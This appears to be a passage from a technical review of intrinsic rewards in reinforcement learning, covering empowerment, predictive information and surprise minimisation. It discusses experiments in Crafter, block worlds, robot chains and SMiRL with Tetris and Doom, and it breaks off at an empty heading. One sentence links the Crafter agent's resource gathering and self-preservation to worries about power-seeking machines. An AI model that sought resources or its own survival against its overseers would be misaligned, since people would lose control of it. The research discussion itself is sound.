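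- In the robot tasks, SEE trains its classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in a skill's path. When Ji and colleagues trained it only on pairs that began where a skill began, as the definition of empowerment requires, it did about equally well with the cubes but failed in the first ant task. In the game, the stricter version gave the better empowerment estimates.

The game is Crafter, which resembles a simplified *Minecraft*. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and SEE received no reward for any of them. The agent saw 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings, but only the 12 that describe its inventory counted as outcomes. Ji and colleagues excluded health and hunger because the agent could otherwise gain empowerment from a skill that lowered its health.

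SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode after a billion training steps, averaged over five training runs that were each tested in 128 random worlds. The best earlier result for an intrinsic reward was about 5.5. The improvement looks real, but the comparison is inexact. Ji and colleagues took the 5.5 from another paper instead of rerunning that method. SEE also copies the game partway through an episode and plays out extra skills from the copy to train its classifier. This adds 0.9 simulated steps for every ordinary one, and the billion steps don't include these. Ji and colleagues didn't run the two older empowerment methods in Crafter.

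It is also unclear how much of the score comes from empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left out the term that discourages exploration throughout training, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, the most of any version, but its values no longer estimated empowerment. When they included the term from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. Some of the score probably comes from the exploration that skill learning produces as a by-product.

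### Gathering, building and fighting

Within the first 100 steps, the seeking policy learned to collect wood and saplings, build a crafting table and make tools. This fits the theory, because an agent with wood and a table can do more than one without them. The result is less surprising when only control of the inventory counts, since an agent can hardly control its inventory without collecting things. But nobody told the agent which items were useful, or that it needed a table to make tools.

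The agent then used its skills to mine stone, craft more tools and plant saplings. Ji and colleagues also describe it building a "house" out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear, and dodging or killing zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for each step it survived learned to stay alive but never learned the more complex crafting. Gathering resources and self-preservation are both behaviours that researchers worry about in power-seeking machines.

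The evidence for these behaviours is weaker than for the achievement count. The detailed examples of gathering, house-building and fighting each come from a single training run. Ji and colleagues also show selected episodes of building from the other four runs, but they don't say how often the agents built or whether the structures kept enemies out.

The house is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues list house-building among the skills, which the agent carries out after the seeking policy has finished. The skill policy is rewarded for making its skills recognisable, and placing a table or a plant changes the inventory, which the classifier uses to identify the skill. The agent might therefore build because placing objects makes a skill easy to identify, rather than because shelter gives it more options later. They saw the house early in training, probably while the skill reward still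 left out the term needed to estimate empowerment. Gathering is better evidence that the agent seeks empowered states, because the seeking policy does it.

### Reshaping a small world

An older set of experiments shows the link between empowerment and building much more clearly. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a tiny world of earth blocks, also inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent could carry one block at a time, and at each step it could move, pick up or place a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. Like the agents described earlier, it always took the action leading to the most empowered state, with empowerment estimated 15 steps ahead.

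With 12 actions, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so the agent tried 1,000 of them at random in an exact simulation of the world and counted the different positions it reached. This underestimates empowerment because it misses places that only a few sequences reach. Salge and colleagues thought the method also had advantages, because the randomness helped the agent leave minor peaks in empowerment and the estimate favoured places it could reach in many ways, which it is less likely to lose if something blocks its path.

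Salge and colleagues first gave the same program three different bodies, in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug downwards and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared them out of the middle. An agent that couldn't climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. When they placed the other bodies in the finished worlds, the climber's and flyer's worlds each best suited the kind of body that had made them.

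A further experiment included lava, which kills an agent that stands next to it. In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of the ground. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed within 50 turns. It had no goal of crossing, but carrying a block let it reach more positions than having none, and placing the block let it reach more still.

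In another world, the lava spread from one corner. The agent most often ended up on a small island it had built. Sometimes it dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and sometimes it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. It never died in about 50 trials, even though it had no separate penalty for dying.

The agent in these experiments chose every action to seek empowered states, so there is little doubt about why it built things. But it had a perfect simulation of a world with no randomness, and only its own position counted as an outcome. SEE had to learn everything from experience in a much larger game. Taken together, both sets of experiments make it plausible that empowerment leads to building in large worlds too, but SEE would need a test that distinguishes building for later control from building to make a skill recognisable.

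### Does empowerment help an agent explore?

Salge and colleagues' agent already knew how its world worked. They point out that an agent without this knowledge could avoid places it hasn't explored, because its model may make them look unpredictable, so it expects little control there. Visiting such a place and improving the model might have given the agent more empowerment in the long run. But an agent that needs an accurate model to control its world might instead explore in order to get one.

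Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested this in small grid worlds where the only outside reward comes at the end. They trained two networks to predict the next observation, one from the current observation alone and the other from the current observation and the action. The intrinsic reward was the first network's error minus the second's, so it was large when knowing the action improved the prediction. They compared an agent that received both this reward and the outside reward with two others. One received only the outside reward, and the other received the outside reward plus a curiosity reward for observations unlike those it had seen before.

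The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, before an agent reliably reached the goal. Each average covers ten runs, and a run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

| Task | Outside reward only | With curiosity | With the empowerment-like reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fetch a key, then a ball behind a locked door | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

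In the first task, the empowerment-like reward clearly improved on no intrinsic reward, but curiosity was twice as fast. In the second, the differences weren't statistically significant. When Massari and colleagues left out one unusual run, curiosity beat both the empowerment-like reward and no intrinsic reward, which didn't differ from each other. In the third, the empowerment-like reward was fastest, but its lead over the agent without an intrinsic reward was small (p = 0.041). Massari and colleagues chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the results, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

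The reward is only loosely related to empowerment. It has a one-step horizon, and it relates to the variational bound only under three assumptions about how the networks behave. Massari and colleagues call the reward "empowerment-inspired" and their evidence preliminary, which seems right. The evidence shows that rewarding control can help an agent find a distant goal, but it gives little reason to prefer this reward to curiosity.

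### Learning empowerment from old recordings

A robot's owner may have many recordings of earlier behaviour, and it would be useful to know from these which places are worth exploring. SEE can't find this out, because its classifier has to know which skill the agent was carrying out, and recordings have no skill codes. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, solve this by predicting where skills would lead without ever running them. The calculation has three parts:

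1. A network learns how likely each of 50 skills is to take the agent from one state to another. It builds up these long-range predictions from single recorded steps. The chance of reaching a distant state from here depends on the chance of reaching it from the next state, so the network can learn about a skill that nobody has ever carried out from beginning to end.
2. A policy adjusts the 50 skills so that their predicted futures become easier to tell apart. A penalty keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, because the predictions become unreliable for actions that nobody tried.
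3. The estimate for a state is the mutual information between the skill and the predicted future.

This estimate can be too high, unlike the variational bound, because the same network predicts the futures and supplies the probabilities for scoring them. Garg and colleagues couldn't compare it with the true empowerment, which is too hard to calculate in these worlds, so they checked whether it looked sensible.

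The empowerment estimate was highest at a maze's two junctions and low in its dead ends. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it dropped sharply at their entrances. With the ant and the ball, it rose as the ant approached the ball and dropped as soon as the ant kicked it away. It also rose as a robot arm grasped a cube, but fell while the arm carried the cube, because the gripper had to stay closed. Four older estimators, which Garg and colleagues adapted to work from recordings, did worse. The best of them gave a noisy map that showed only the broad pattern.

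They then used the estimate to guide agents that were learning to reach goals and were rewarded only when they did. A network learned to predict the highest empowerment that the agent would reach at any point in an episode, before or after the current step, and this prediction served as a bonus. Adding empowerment itself to the reward could have kept an agent in highly empowered states when it needed to move on. With the bonus, an agent gains by passing through a junction and loses nothing by leaving it.

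Garg and colleagues tested nine combinations of task and recording type, covering four tasks, and ran each combination five times. They compared the agent with the same agent without the bonus.

| Task | Number of goals | Recordings with which the bonus helped | Recordings with which it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 25 | Long purposeful runs; short segments | Near-random wandering |
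| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | Short segments | Long purposeful runs |
| Ant pushing a ball | 8 | None | Long purposeful runs; short segments |
| Arm moving a cube | 30 | Purposeful play; very noisy actions | None |

With the bonus, agents learned faster and succeeded more often in five of the nine combinations, and did no worse in the other four. Garg and colleagues also added the bonus to random network distillation, where it helped in the cube task and both mazes, and to SUPE, a method that learns skills from recordings, where it sped up learning in the cube task and the ant maze. This suggests that empowerment provides some information that a preference for novelty does not.

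However, the ant with the ball, where the map of empowerment looked convincing, was the one task in which the bonus never improved on the basic agent. An accurate map of control doesn't necessarily help if the agent already has to go to the ball to finish the task. Garg and colleagues also tried three strengths of the bonus for each combination and reported the best one. The agents with random network distillation were tuned similarly, but the basic agent had no bonus to tune, so the comparison with it somewhat favours the empowerment bonus.

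The estimate also depends on what the recordings contain. In the short segments with the ball, the ant nearly always dribbles when it is near the ball. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty for departing from recorded actions ten times stronger, the ant also dribbled under all 50 skills, and the map showed a low estimate at the place where the ant has the most control.

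## What does an agent that maximises predictive information do?

Predictive information scores an agent's policy by measuring what the agent's sensors pick up while it follows that policy, whereas empowerment scores a state by what the agent could do from there, whatever its policy. William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby defined predictive information in a 2001 paper and used it to measure the complexity of a series of observations. Physicists had studied the same quantity in the 1980s under names such as excess entropy.

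### Varied but predictable

The mutual information between the past and future of the sensor stream splits into two entropies:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

The first term rewards variety, and the second penalises unpredictability. A constant stream scores zero because its future has no entropy. A random stream also scores zero, because knowing the past doesn't help predict the future, so the two terms are equal. The television that shows one of eight pictures at random scores 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If it runs through the pictures in a fixed order, it scores 3 bits, even though the agent watching has no control over them.

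An agent can't record its entire past and future, so robot experiments use a one-step version, I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁), where Sₜ is the observation at time t. This equals the full quantity only if the next observation depends on nothing but the current one. Suppose each observation is a 0 or a 1, and 90% of the time it repeats the observation two steps earlier. Neighbouring observations are independent, so the one-step version is zero, although the whole past provides 1.06 bits of information about the future.

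### Why the drive favours instability

Suppose a robot has a single sensor reading x that changes at each step according to

x′ = ax + noise

Here a is the share of the current reading that carries over to the next, which depends partly on the controller. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ². If a is between −1 and 1, disturbances die out and the reading settles into a spread with variance σ²/(1 − a²). For someone who knows the current reading, the next one has a variance of only σ². The entropy of a Gaussian variable rises by half the logarithm of its variance, so

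I(x; x′) = ½ log₂[σ²/(1 − a²)] − ½ log₂ σ² = −½ log₂(1 − a²)

The size of the noise cancels out, and only a matters.

| a | Variance of the reading (noise variance = 1) | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 2.83 |

A controller that maximises this score pushes a towards 1 or −1; near −1, the reading swings from side to side. Disturbances take longer to fade, so the reading wanders further, but each step is as predictable as before. At 1 the score is infinite and the reading no longer settles into a fixed spread. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) gives the version for many sensors, but its printed covariance matrix, I − LLᵀ, should be inverted.

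Real motors have a top speed, which keeps the reading from growing forever. A simple model of a wheel with one neuron is x′ = tanh(Cx) + noise, where C is the strength of the feedback and tanh levels off for large inputs. The wheel tends to slow to a stop when C is below 1 and to keep turning in the same direction when C is above 1. Predictive information is highest when C is slightly above 1, where the wheel keeps its direction for a while but a push can still reverse it.

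In 2008, Nihat Ay and colleagues turned the measure into a learning rule for robots. They assumed that the next observation is a fixed function of the current observation and action, plus Gaussian noise. *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2009) explains that under this assumption the rule is equivalent to homeokinesis, a principle Ralf Der proposed in 2001. In another 2008 paper, Der and colleagues linked five two-wheeled robots into a chain and tried a range of controller settings. The robots moved well together at the settings with high predictive information, and readings from a single wheel were enough to show this.

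### Chains of robots

Zahedi and colleagues then dropped the assumption about how the robot's world works. They simulated chains of one, three or five two-wheeled robots in an empty 8-by-8-metre arena. In the simplest set-up, each wheel had its own controller, which received only the wheel's current speed, rounded to one of four values, and chose a target speed from the same four. The robots couldn't communicate, so they affected one another only by pushing and pulling.

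Each controller recorded how often it observed each speed and which speed followed each action. From this record it calculated how a small change in its policy would affect predictive information, and ten times a second it changed the policy in the direction that increased predictive information. This isn't reinforcement learning, because the controller calculates the improvement directly. The calculation is approximate because it ignores the effect of a new policy on how often each speed occurs.

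In the other set-up, one controller ran both wheels of a robot and could take both speeds into account. No controller ran a whole chain. After about 28 simulated hours, Zahedi and colleagues calculated each robot's predictive information from finer recordings, which allow a maximum of 9.81 bits.

| Robots in the chain | One controller per robot (bits) | One controller per wheel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
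| 1 | 2.60 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The chains with separate wheel controllers also coordinated better. A chain travels only if most of its robots push the same way, so Zahedi and colleagues judged coordination by how widely the middle robot travelled within short periods. The chain of five robots with ten controllers was the first to explore well, followed by the chain of three robots with six.

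The single robot with two controllers came closest to the ideal of a varied but predictable stream, scoring 1.80 of the 2 bits possible with four speeds. When it drove straight, each wheel alternated between a faster and a slower speed. At the slower speed, the controller broke this pattern about one time in twenty, which could reverse the wheel. Over a long period, the wheel therefore went through all four speeds, but its next speed was nearly always predictable. The alternation doesn't help the robot get anywhere, but it allows a higher score, because a wheel with just one speed in each direction could score at most 1 bit.

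In the chain of three, a wheel's controller commanded a reversal about 40% of the time when the wheel was moving fast. Zahedi and colleagues estimate that the chain changed direction only if four controllers switched together, with a probability of about 0.4⁴, or 3%. When one controller switched on its own, the rest of the chain dragged its wheel along. Much of the coordination therefore comes from the physical links, which average out the controllers' separate commands.

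The joint controller did worse, which is surprising because it can do anything that two separate controllers can. To find out why, Zahedi and colleagues merged the single robot's two successful wheel controllers into a joint controller and let it continue learning. It kept both the behaviour and the high score. A joint controller could therefore use the good solution, but one that started from nothing got stuck at a worse one. Different learning rates didn't fix this. The result reflects how easily the learning rule finds good solutions more than it reflects the drive itself. Zahedi and colleagues also give only one figure for each set-up, without a spread over repeated runs.

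A higher score doesn't always mean better coordination. The single robots scored highest because no other robot disturbed their wheels, but the longer chains explored faster.

### A robot that never settles

The one-step measure assumes that the sensor stream has fixed statistics, but a robot that keeps changing its behaviour doesn't have any. Martius and colleagues therefore defined a time-local version, which is the mutual information between the last two observations, given the exact observation τ steps ago. They used τ = 2, the shortest window that gives a score above zero. For a single sensor, the calculation works as follows:

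1. A model learns to predict the next observation. Whatever it gets wrong counts as noise.
2. Starting from the observation two steps ago, the model predicts the present one. The error in this prediction is the newest noise plus the previous noise multiplied by L, the factor by which the system amplifies a small disturbance in one step.
3. The time-local predictive information is ½ log₂(1 + L²).
4. The controller adjusts its connections to increase this number, which means amplifying small disturbances more.

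A longer window adds L⁴, L⁶ and so on inside the brackets, and an infinite window gives the earlier formula with L in place of a. When L is 0.9, the two-step version gives 0.43 bits, compared with 1.20 from the earlier formula. Unlike that formula, the two-step version gives a finite number when L is greater than 1, so the robot can pass through unstable phases.

The controller is a single layer of neurons with output tanh(Cs + h), where s is the list of sensor readings, C contains the connection strengths and h contains the thresholds. The learning rule strengthens connections that amplify disturbances. It also pulls neurons back from extreme outputs, where tanh is nearly flat and the neurons barely respond to the sensors.

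The rule leaves out the part of the formula that penalises noise. Martius and colleagues assume that the controller doesn't affect the size of the prediction errors, because such simple controllers tend to behave predictably. The rule therefore promotes only variety in the robots' behaviour, and relies on the controllers being simple to keep it predictable.

With a single neuron, the rule produces a steady back-and-forth motion, even without random input. While the output is positive, the rule lowers the threshold h until the output suddenly turns negative, and then it raises h until the output turns positive again. The robot never reaches a final behaviour, because the rule destabilises each one it settles into. Martius and colleagues call this "exploration dynamics" rather than learning, since "nothing is learnt".

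They tested the rule on two simulated robots. One of them, the Armband, is a flexible ring with 18 joints, each controlled by its own neuron. Its motors are too weak to hold it in the shape of a wheel. With fixed controllers, it hardly moved, whatever the feedback strength. When the thresholds could change quickly enough, it began to roll, although no neuron had any information about the other joints. It climbed over an obstacle and turned back at a wall. When they switched the rule off, the Armband stopped, and when they switched it on again, it started again. The rolling therefore depends on the controllers continuing to change, and the robot doesn't keep it as a skill.

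The second robot was a humanoid with 17 joints, and a single network that received only the joint angles controlled its whole body. Martius and colleagues put it on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit, with three slightly different starting poses in each place. All 12 runs lasted 40 simulated minutes and started from the same controller, which had already developed on the bungee cord. Controllers from runs in the same place ended up similar, and those from the pit differed most from the others.

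Over short periods, a few patterns of joint movement accounted for most of the humanoid's motion. Over longer periods the number of patterns rose, because the robot switched between coordinated behaviours, sometimes returning to an earlier one. This number was higher than with controllers that didn't change. These results are good evidence that the rule produces varied, coordinated movement that depends on the body and its surroundings. Martius and colleagues didn't test whether the movements were useful for anything.

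### More is not always better

*Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (Martius and Olbrich, 2015) points out that maximising predictive information conflicts with the behaviour people hope it will produce. Many natural behaviours are simple. In steady walking, for example, a single number, the phase of the stride, roughly determines every joint angle. Predictive information rises with the number of independent ways in which the body moves, so an agent that fully maximised it would avoid such simple patterns. The robots in the study used a simplified version of the time-local rule, which gives more clearly defined movements. A snake-like robot crawled or rolled sideways, and a six-legged robot was jumping with its whole body after eight minutes.

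The score also depends on how finely the sensors measure. In a system without noise, it grows without limit as the measurements become finer, as empowerment does. Martius and Olbrich found that the resolution can change which of two behaviours scores higher. With a standard estimator at the finest scale, the six-legged robot scored about 13 bits after two minutes, when it only bobbed up and down, and about 6 bits after eight minutes, when it was jumping. The jumping was noisier at that scale. Martius and Olbrich's own measure of complexity, taken at a coarser scale, rose from about 1 bit to about 7. Researchers who use predictive information as a drive therefore influence which behaviours score well when they choose a resolution.

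The drive leads to the boundary between order and disorder with the wheel, but it doesn't in every system. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, calculated predictive information for the Ising model, a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They treated each site as an agent that senses how well it matches its neighbours and either flips or stays the same. They compared the scores for different strengths of alignment, without training the sites to maximise anything.

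Under Glauber dynamics, a standard rule for flipping, predictive information was highest near the critical strength, where the grid changes from disorder to order. Under Metropolis dynamics, another standard rule, it was highest when the sites had almost no influence on one another. The formulas for the two rules offer a likely explanation. When influence is that weak, a chosen site flips nearly every time under the Metropolis rule, so its next observation is predictably the opposite of its current one, whereas under the Glauber rule it flips only half the time. A small difference in how the agents move can therefore determine whether maximising predictive information leads to the critical point or to disorder. Under both rules, empowerment was highest when the sites were strongly aligned.

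### Adding the drive to a task

If predictive information makes a robot try out coordinated movements, it might help the robot learn a task. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (Zahedi, Martius and Ay, 2013) tested this by adding the one-step measure to the task reward as a bonus. The learning method tries random changes to the whole controller and shifts it towards those that do better. The paper also tested a bonus for entropy alone, which rewards varied observations whether or not they are predictable.

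The bonus made no noticeable difference when a six-legged robot with a well-designed controller learned to walk. The robot already received a reward for every bit of progress and learned quickly without the bonus. The bonus helped much more when another six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled trap and received a reward only once it was outside. The table gives the approximate number of training rounds needed, averaged over 30 runs, with a bonus weight of 1%.

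| Height of the wall | No bonus | With predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

However, the robots trained with the bonus ended up no better than the others, and in some cases worse. The entropy bonus gave similar results, so the speed-up doesn't show that predictability matters. Early in training, the robot gets no reward unless it happens to escape, and any bonus that makes it move in varied ways will help it escape. Zahedi and colleagues also couldn't calculate predictive information for the robot's whole body, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Instead they added up the values for 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints, which may miss patterns that involve more of the body.

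In the remaining task, a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it. Small bonuses for predictive information seemed to speed up early learning, but the differences weren't significant. With the best-performing type of controller, entropy bonuses of every strength sped up learning and improved the final result. The pole's motion was already regular, so the agent had little to gain in predictability. Zahedi and colleagues suspect that rewarding predictability merely dampened exploration.

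A balanced pole also gives an almost constant sensor stream, which has almost no predictive information. Once the agent has learned to balance the pole, the bonus rewards it for moving the pole again. Zahedi and colleagues kept the bonus at a constant strength because they wanted a drive that never ran out, but after seeing their results, they suggested phasing out the bonus as the agent learns.

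## How can minimising surprise produce useful behaviour?

A balanced pole offers little predictive information, but it also produces little surprisal, so an agent that minimises surprise has a reason to keep it upright. Since the pole won't stay up by itself, the agent has to learn to balance it. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method called SMiRL (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), which they first released in 2019.

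The premise is that the real world keeps disrupting whatever lives in it. People build homes and supply them with water, food and heat so that their surroundings stay predictable despite storms and decay. An agent that does nothing in such a world goes through many different states, so it needs skill to keep its observations familiar.

The method therefore assumes an unstable world. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that without disruptions, doing nothing would keep things stable. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), surprise-minimising agents learned to catch randomly moving butterflies, which left fewer things changing, but stood still in a static maze.

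### The algorithm

SMiRL rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the current episode. Each episode is a new lifetime and goes like this:

1. The agent's memory starts with only the opening state.
2. The program fits a density model to the states in memory. This model, with parameters θ, gives a probability p(s) to every state s.
3. The policy receives the current state, θ and the time step, and chooses an action.
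4. The world moves to a new state, s′. The reward is log p(s′), the negative of its surprisal under the model fitted before it arrived.
5. The new state goes into memory, and the program returns to step 2.
6. When the episode ends, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the program empties the memory.

The density model can be simple. For *Tetris*, where the player fits falling blocks into rows, θ is the fraction of past boards in which each cell was full. For a robot, θ is the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each sensor reading. Leaving out constants, the reward is then the negative of log σ + (s − μ)²/2σ², summed over the readings. The first term favours readings that vary little, and the second penalises readings far from their mean.

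Berseth and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder on raw images, which are harder to model. This network learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. The network keeps learning across episodes, but the means and standard deviations of the compressed states reset at the start of each one.

The policy needs θ as an input because the reward for a state depends on the agent's history. A shelter is unfamiliar at first and becomes more familiar the longer the agent stays there. Without θ, the policy could get different rewards for the same action in the same state, with nothing in its input to explain the difference. With θ, it can learn how its actions will change which states are familiar, and can choose actions that increase surprise now but reduce it later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of building a house. Construction involves many unfamiliar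 states, but the finished house keeps out the weather.

### One block in one cell

As an example, a density model could estimate whether a single cell in a falling-block game will be empty or full. The model starts with one count for each state, so that neither has a probability of zero. The probability that the cell is empty next is (times observed empty + 1) ÷ (states observed + 2). The episode opens with the cell empty, so this probability is 2/3 at the first step. The table gives the reward in bits for three ways the next six steps could go.

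| Step | Cell stays empty | Full at step 3, then cleared | Full from step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| 4 | −0.26 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.49 | −1.22 |
| 6 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −1.00 |
| Total | −2.00 | −4.81 | −7.13 |

Each empty state makes the next one more probable, so the penalty shrinks while the cell stays empty. A block landing at step 3 adds 2 bits of surprise at that step. It adds another 0.81 bits over the next three steps even if the agent clears it straight away, because the model now assigns a lower probability to the cell being empty. Leaving the block there adds a further 2.32 bits.

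The formula doesn't inherently favour empty cells. If the block stayed, the model would assign a higher probability to a full cell than to an empty one from step 7 onwards. But new blocks keep falling in the real game, so a cluttered board can't stay as it is. A player who keeps clearing rows repeatedly sees much the same low pile.

### Why the total reward lowers entropy

Over a long episode, the model's probabilities come to match how often the agent has been in each state, so the average surprisal per step approaches the entropy of the states visited. For example, a cell that is full half the time adds about 1 bit of surprisal per step on average, while one that is full a tenth of the time adds about 0.47 bits. To get more reward, the agent has to concentrate its time on fewer states.

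Hugessen and colleagues restate the formal argument from the SMiRL paper as an inequality:

sum of H(sₜ) ≤ sum of the average of [−log p(sₜ)]

The left side sums the state's entropy over all time steps, and the right side is the expected total surprisal. Using probabilities other than the true ones can only increase expected surprisal, so if the model is fixed in advance, the right side is at least as large as the left. Raising the total reward then lowers an upper bound on the entropy.

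However, SMiRL fits its model to the states of the current episode, so the inequality can fail. Suppose an agent starts each episode in one of eight rooms, chosen at random, and stays there. Across episodes, the entropy of its location is 3 bits at every time step, yet its surprisal drops towards zero as the room becomes familiar. The total surprisal is instead an upper bound on the uncertainty about each new state given the earlier states of the same episode, which is zero here. SMiRL therefore encourages consistency within each episode, but not across episodes.

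### Three meanings of surprise

In research on the brain, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, identified 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and found no consensus on which is right. Papers on intrinsic rewards use the word for at least three quantities:

- Improbability among the states visited, −log p(s). The model records how often similar states have occurred, but not what the agent has just done. SMiRL lowers this quantity.
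- The error of a next-step model, −log p(s′ | s, a). Prediction-error curiosity raises this quantity.
- Improbability under built-in preferences, −log p(o | C). Here o is an observation and C stands for the preferences, so the model describes what the agent is meant to observe, whatever it has observed so far.

The last of these comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory of how organisms choose their actions. In that theory, it is one part of expected free energy, a score for plans that also accounts for how much the agent would learn (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*).

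Suppose an agent has spent 15 of its first 16 steps in a cold room and one in a warm room. The door between them always works, and the agent's next-step model accounts for this. The agent's built-in preferences give the warm room a probability of 15/16 and the cold room 1/16. The table gives the surprisal, in bits, of the agent's next observation.

| Next observation | Among visited states | Under the next-step model | Under built-in preferences |
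|---|---|---|---|
| Cold room, after staying | 0.09 | 0 | 4 |
| Warm room, after using the door | 4 | 0 | 0.09 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead and seeks the states it has visited most often would stay in the cold, while one that follows its preferences would leave. The next-step model provides no basis for choosing between staying and leaving.

SMiRL penalises states that are rare in the agent's experience, even if the agent could predict them, so it is not the exact reverse of curiosity. A lamp that alternates between red and green has no surprisal for an agent that has learned the pattern, but SMiRL penalises the agent by 1 bit per step because each colour appears half the time. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between rewards based on predictions and those based on the distribution of visited states. Since the two quantities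 differ, a designer can reward an agent for both prediction errors and familiar states at the same time.

### Blocks, fireballs and falls

Berseth and colleagues first trained agents with the SMiRL reward alone and compared them with agents trained by two novelty-seeking methods, curiosity with action-based features and random network distillation. In the games, they also trained an agent on the real task reward. They ran each method five times in the games and three times with the robots.

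The SMiRL agent played a version of *Tetris* with a board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces made of three squares. After 2,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly and never let the blocks reach the top, matching the agent trained on the task reward. The novelty-seeking agents made a growing number of different block patterns instead of clearing the blocks, so their scores got worse during training.

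When the blocks reached the top, the board was empty again at the next step, but the episode continued and the agent kept its memory. An empty board is familiar, so losing didn't necessarily bring a penalty in itself. The penalty came from the unfamiliar boards that appeared as the blocks piled up. In *Breakout*, by contrast, a curious agent avoids losing because that would return it to the familiar starting wall, which gives it little reward.

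In one scenario from the shooting game *Doom*, enemies threw fireballs and the agent could only move left or right. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge them and took almost as little damage as the agent trained on the task reward. The variational autoencoder further improved the SMiRL agent's performance. The novelty-seeking agents got worse with training here too.

The robot experiments used a simulated humanoid that could move only in a flat plane, and measured how often it fell:

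- At the edge of a cliff, starting with a forward speed of 1 metre per second, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground.
- On a platform moving backwards at the same speed, it learned to jump forward and stay on for longer.
- On a narrow pedestal, it learned to keep its balance while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it.

SMiRL reduced the proportion of episodes with a fall in all three environments. The novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the moving platform, because there are many ways to fall.

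On the platform, however, SMiRL alone did not easily produce a walking gait. When Berseth and colleagues added a curiosity reward, the robot walked better and stayed on longer. On the pedestal, the same addition sped up learning but gave a similar final result. A curiosity reward can help an agent discover how to stay stable, which a reward for stability doesn't specify.

The clearest sign of planning comes from a haunted house environment, where enemies chased the agent near the start and a safe room lay beyond doors whose positions changed between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors. Its surprisal was higher than usual early in the episode and much lower once it was safe, so it wasn't just choosing the most familiar state at each step.

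These results support the premise, but the tasks suit it well. A *Tetris* player loses by letting clutter build up, and a robot that falls ends up in an irregular pose, so staying stable is nearly the same as succeeding. The tests provide little evidence about tasks that require an agent to bring about something new. Berseth and colleagues reply that the usual benchmarks are unrealistically static, because nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Their complaint is fair, so neither kind of test gives a neutral comparison between seeking novelty and avoiding it.

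The designer also influences the behaviour by choosing what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues point out that including or leaving out a sensor changes what surprises the agent, and suggest that designers could use this to specify tasks.

### Adding SMiRL to a task reward

A designer who already has a task reward can add the SMiRL reward to it:

r = r(task) + α × r(SMiRL)

The weight α sets how much familiarity counts in the combined reward. Berseth and colleagues chose it so that the two rewards were similar in size. They describe the added term as a stability reward for tasks where things can go wrong in many ways.

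With SMiRL added to the task reward, a humanoid robot learning to walk at 1 metre per second fell much less often during training and earned more of the task reward. In another *Doom* scenario, the agent could shoot approaching enemies and received a point for each step it survived. It learned much faster with SMiRL than with either novelty-seeking bonus or with the task reward alone.

SMiRL can also use demonstrations. Normally, the agent's memory starts with only the opening state, but the designer can add states for the agent to imitate. Berseth and colleagues put eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long, into the robot's memory, and it fell even less often while learning. In *Tetris*, they started the memory with a picture of a desired board, such as a box or a chequerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture without any record of the actions needed to produce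 it. The added states in effect give the agent a preference, which its own experience gradually dilutes.

### Setting energy prices

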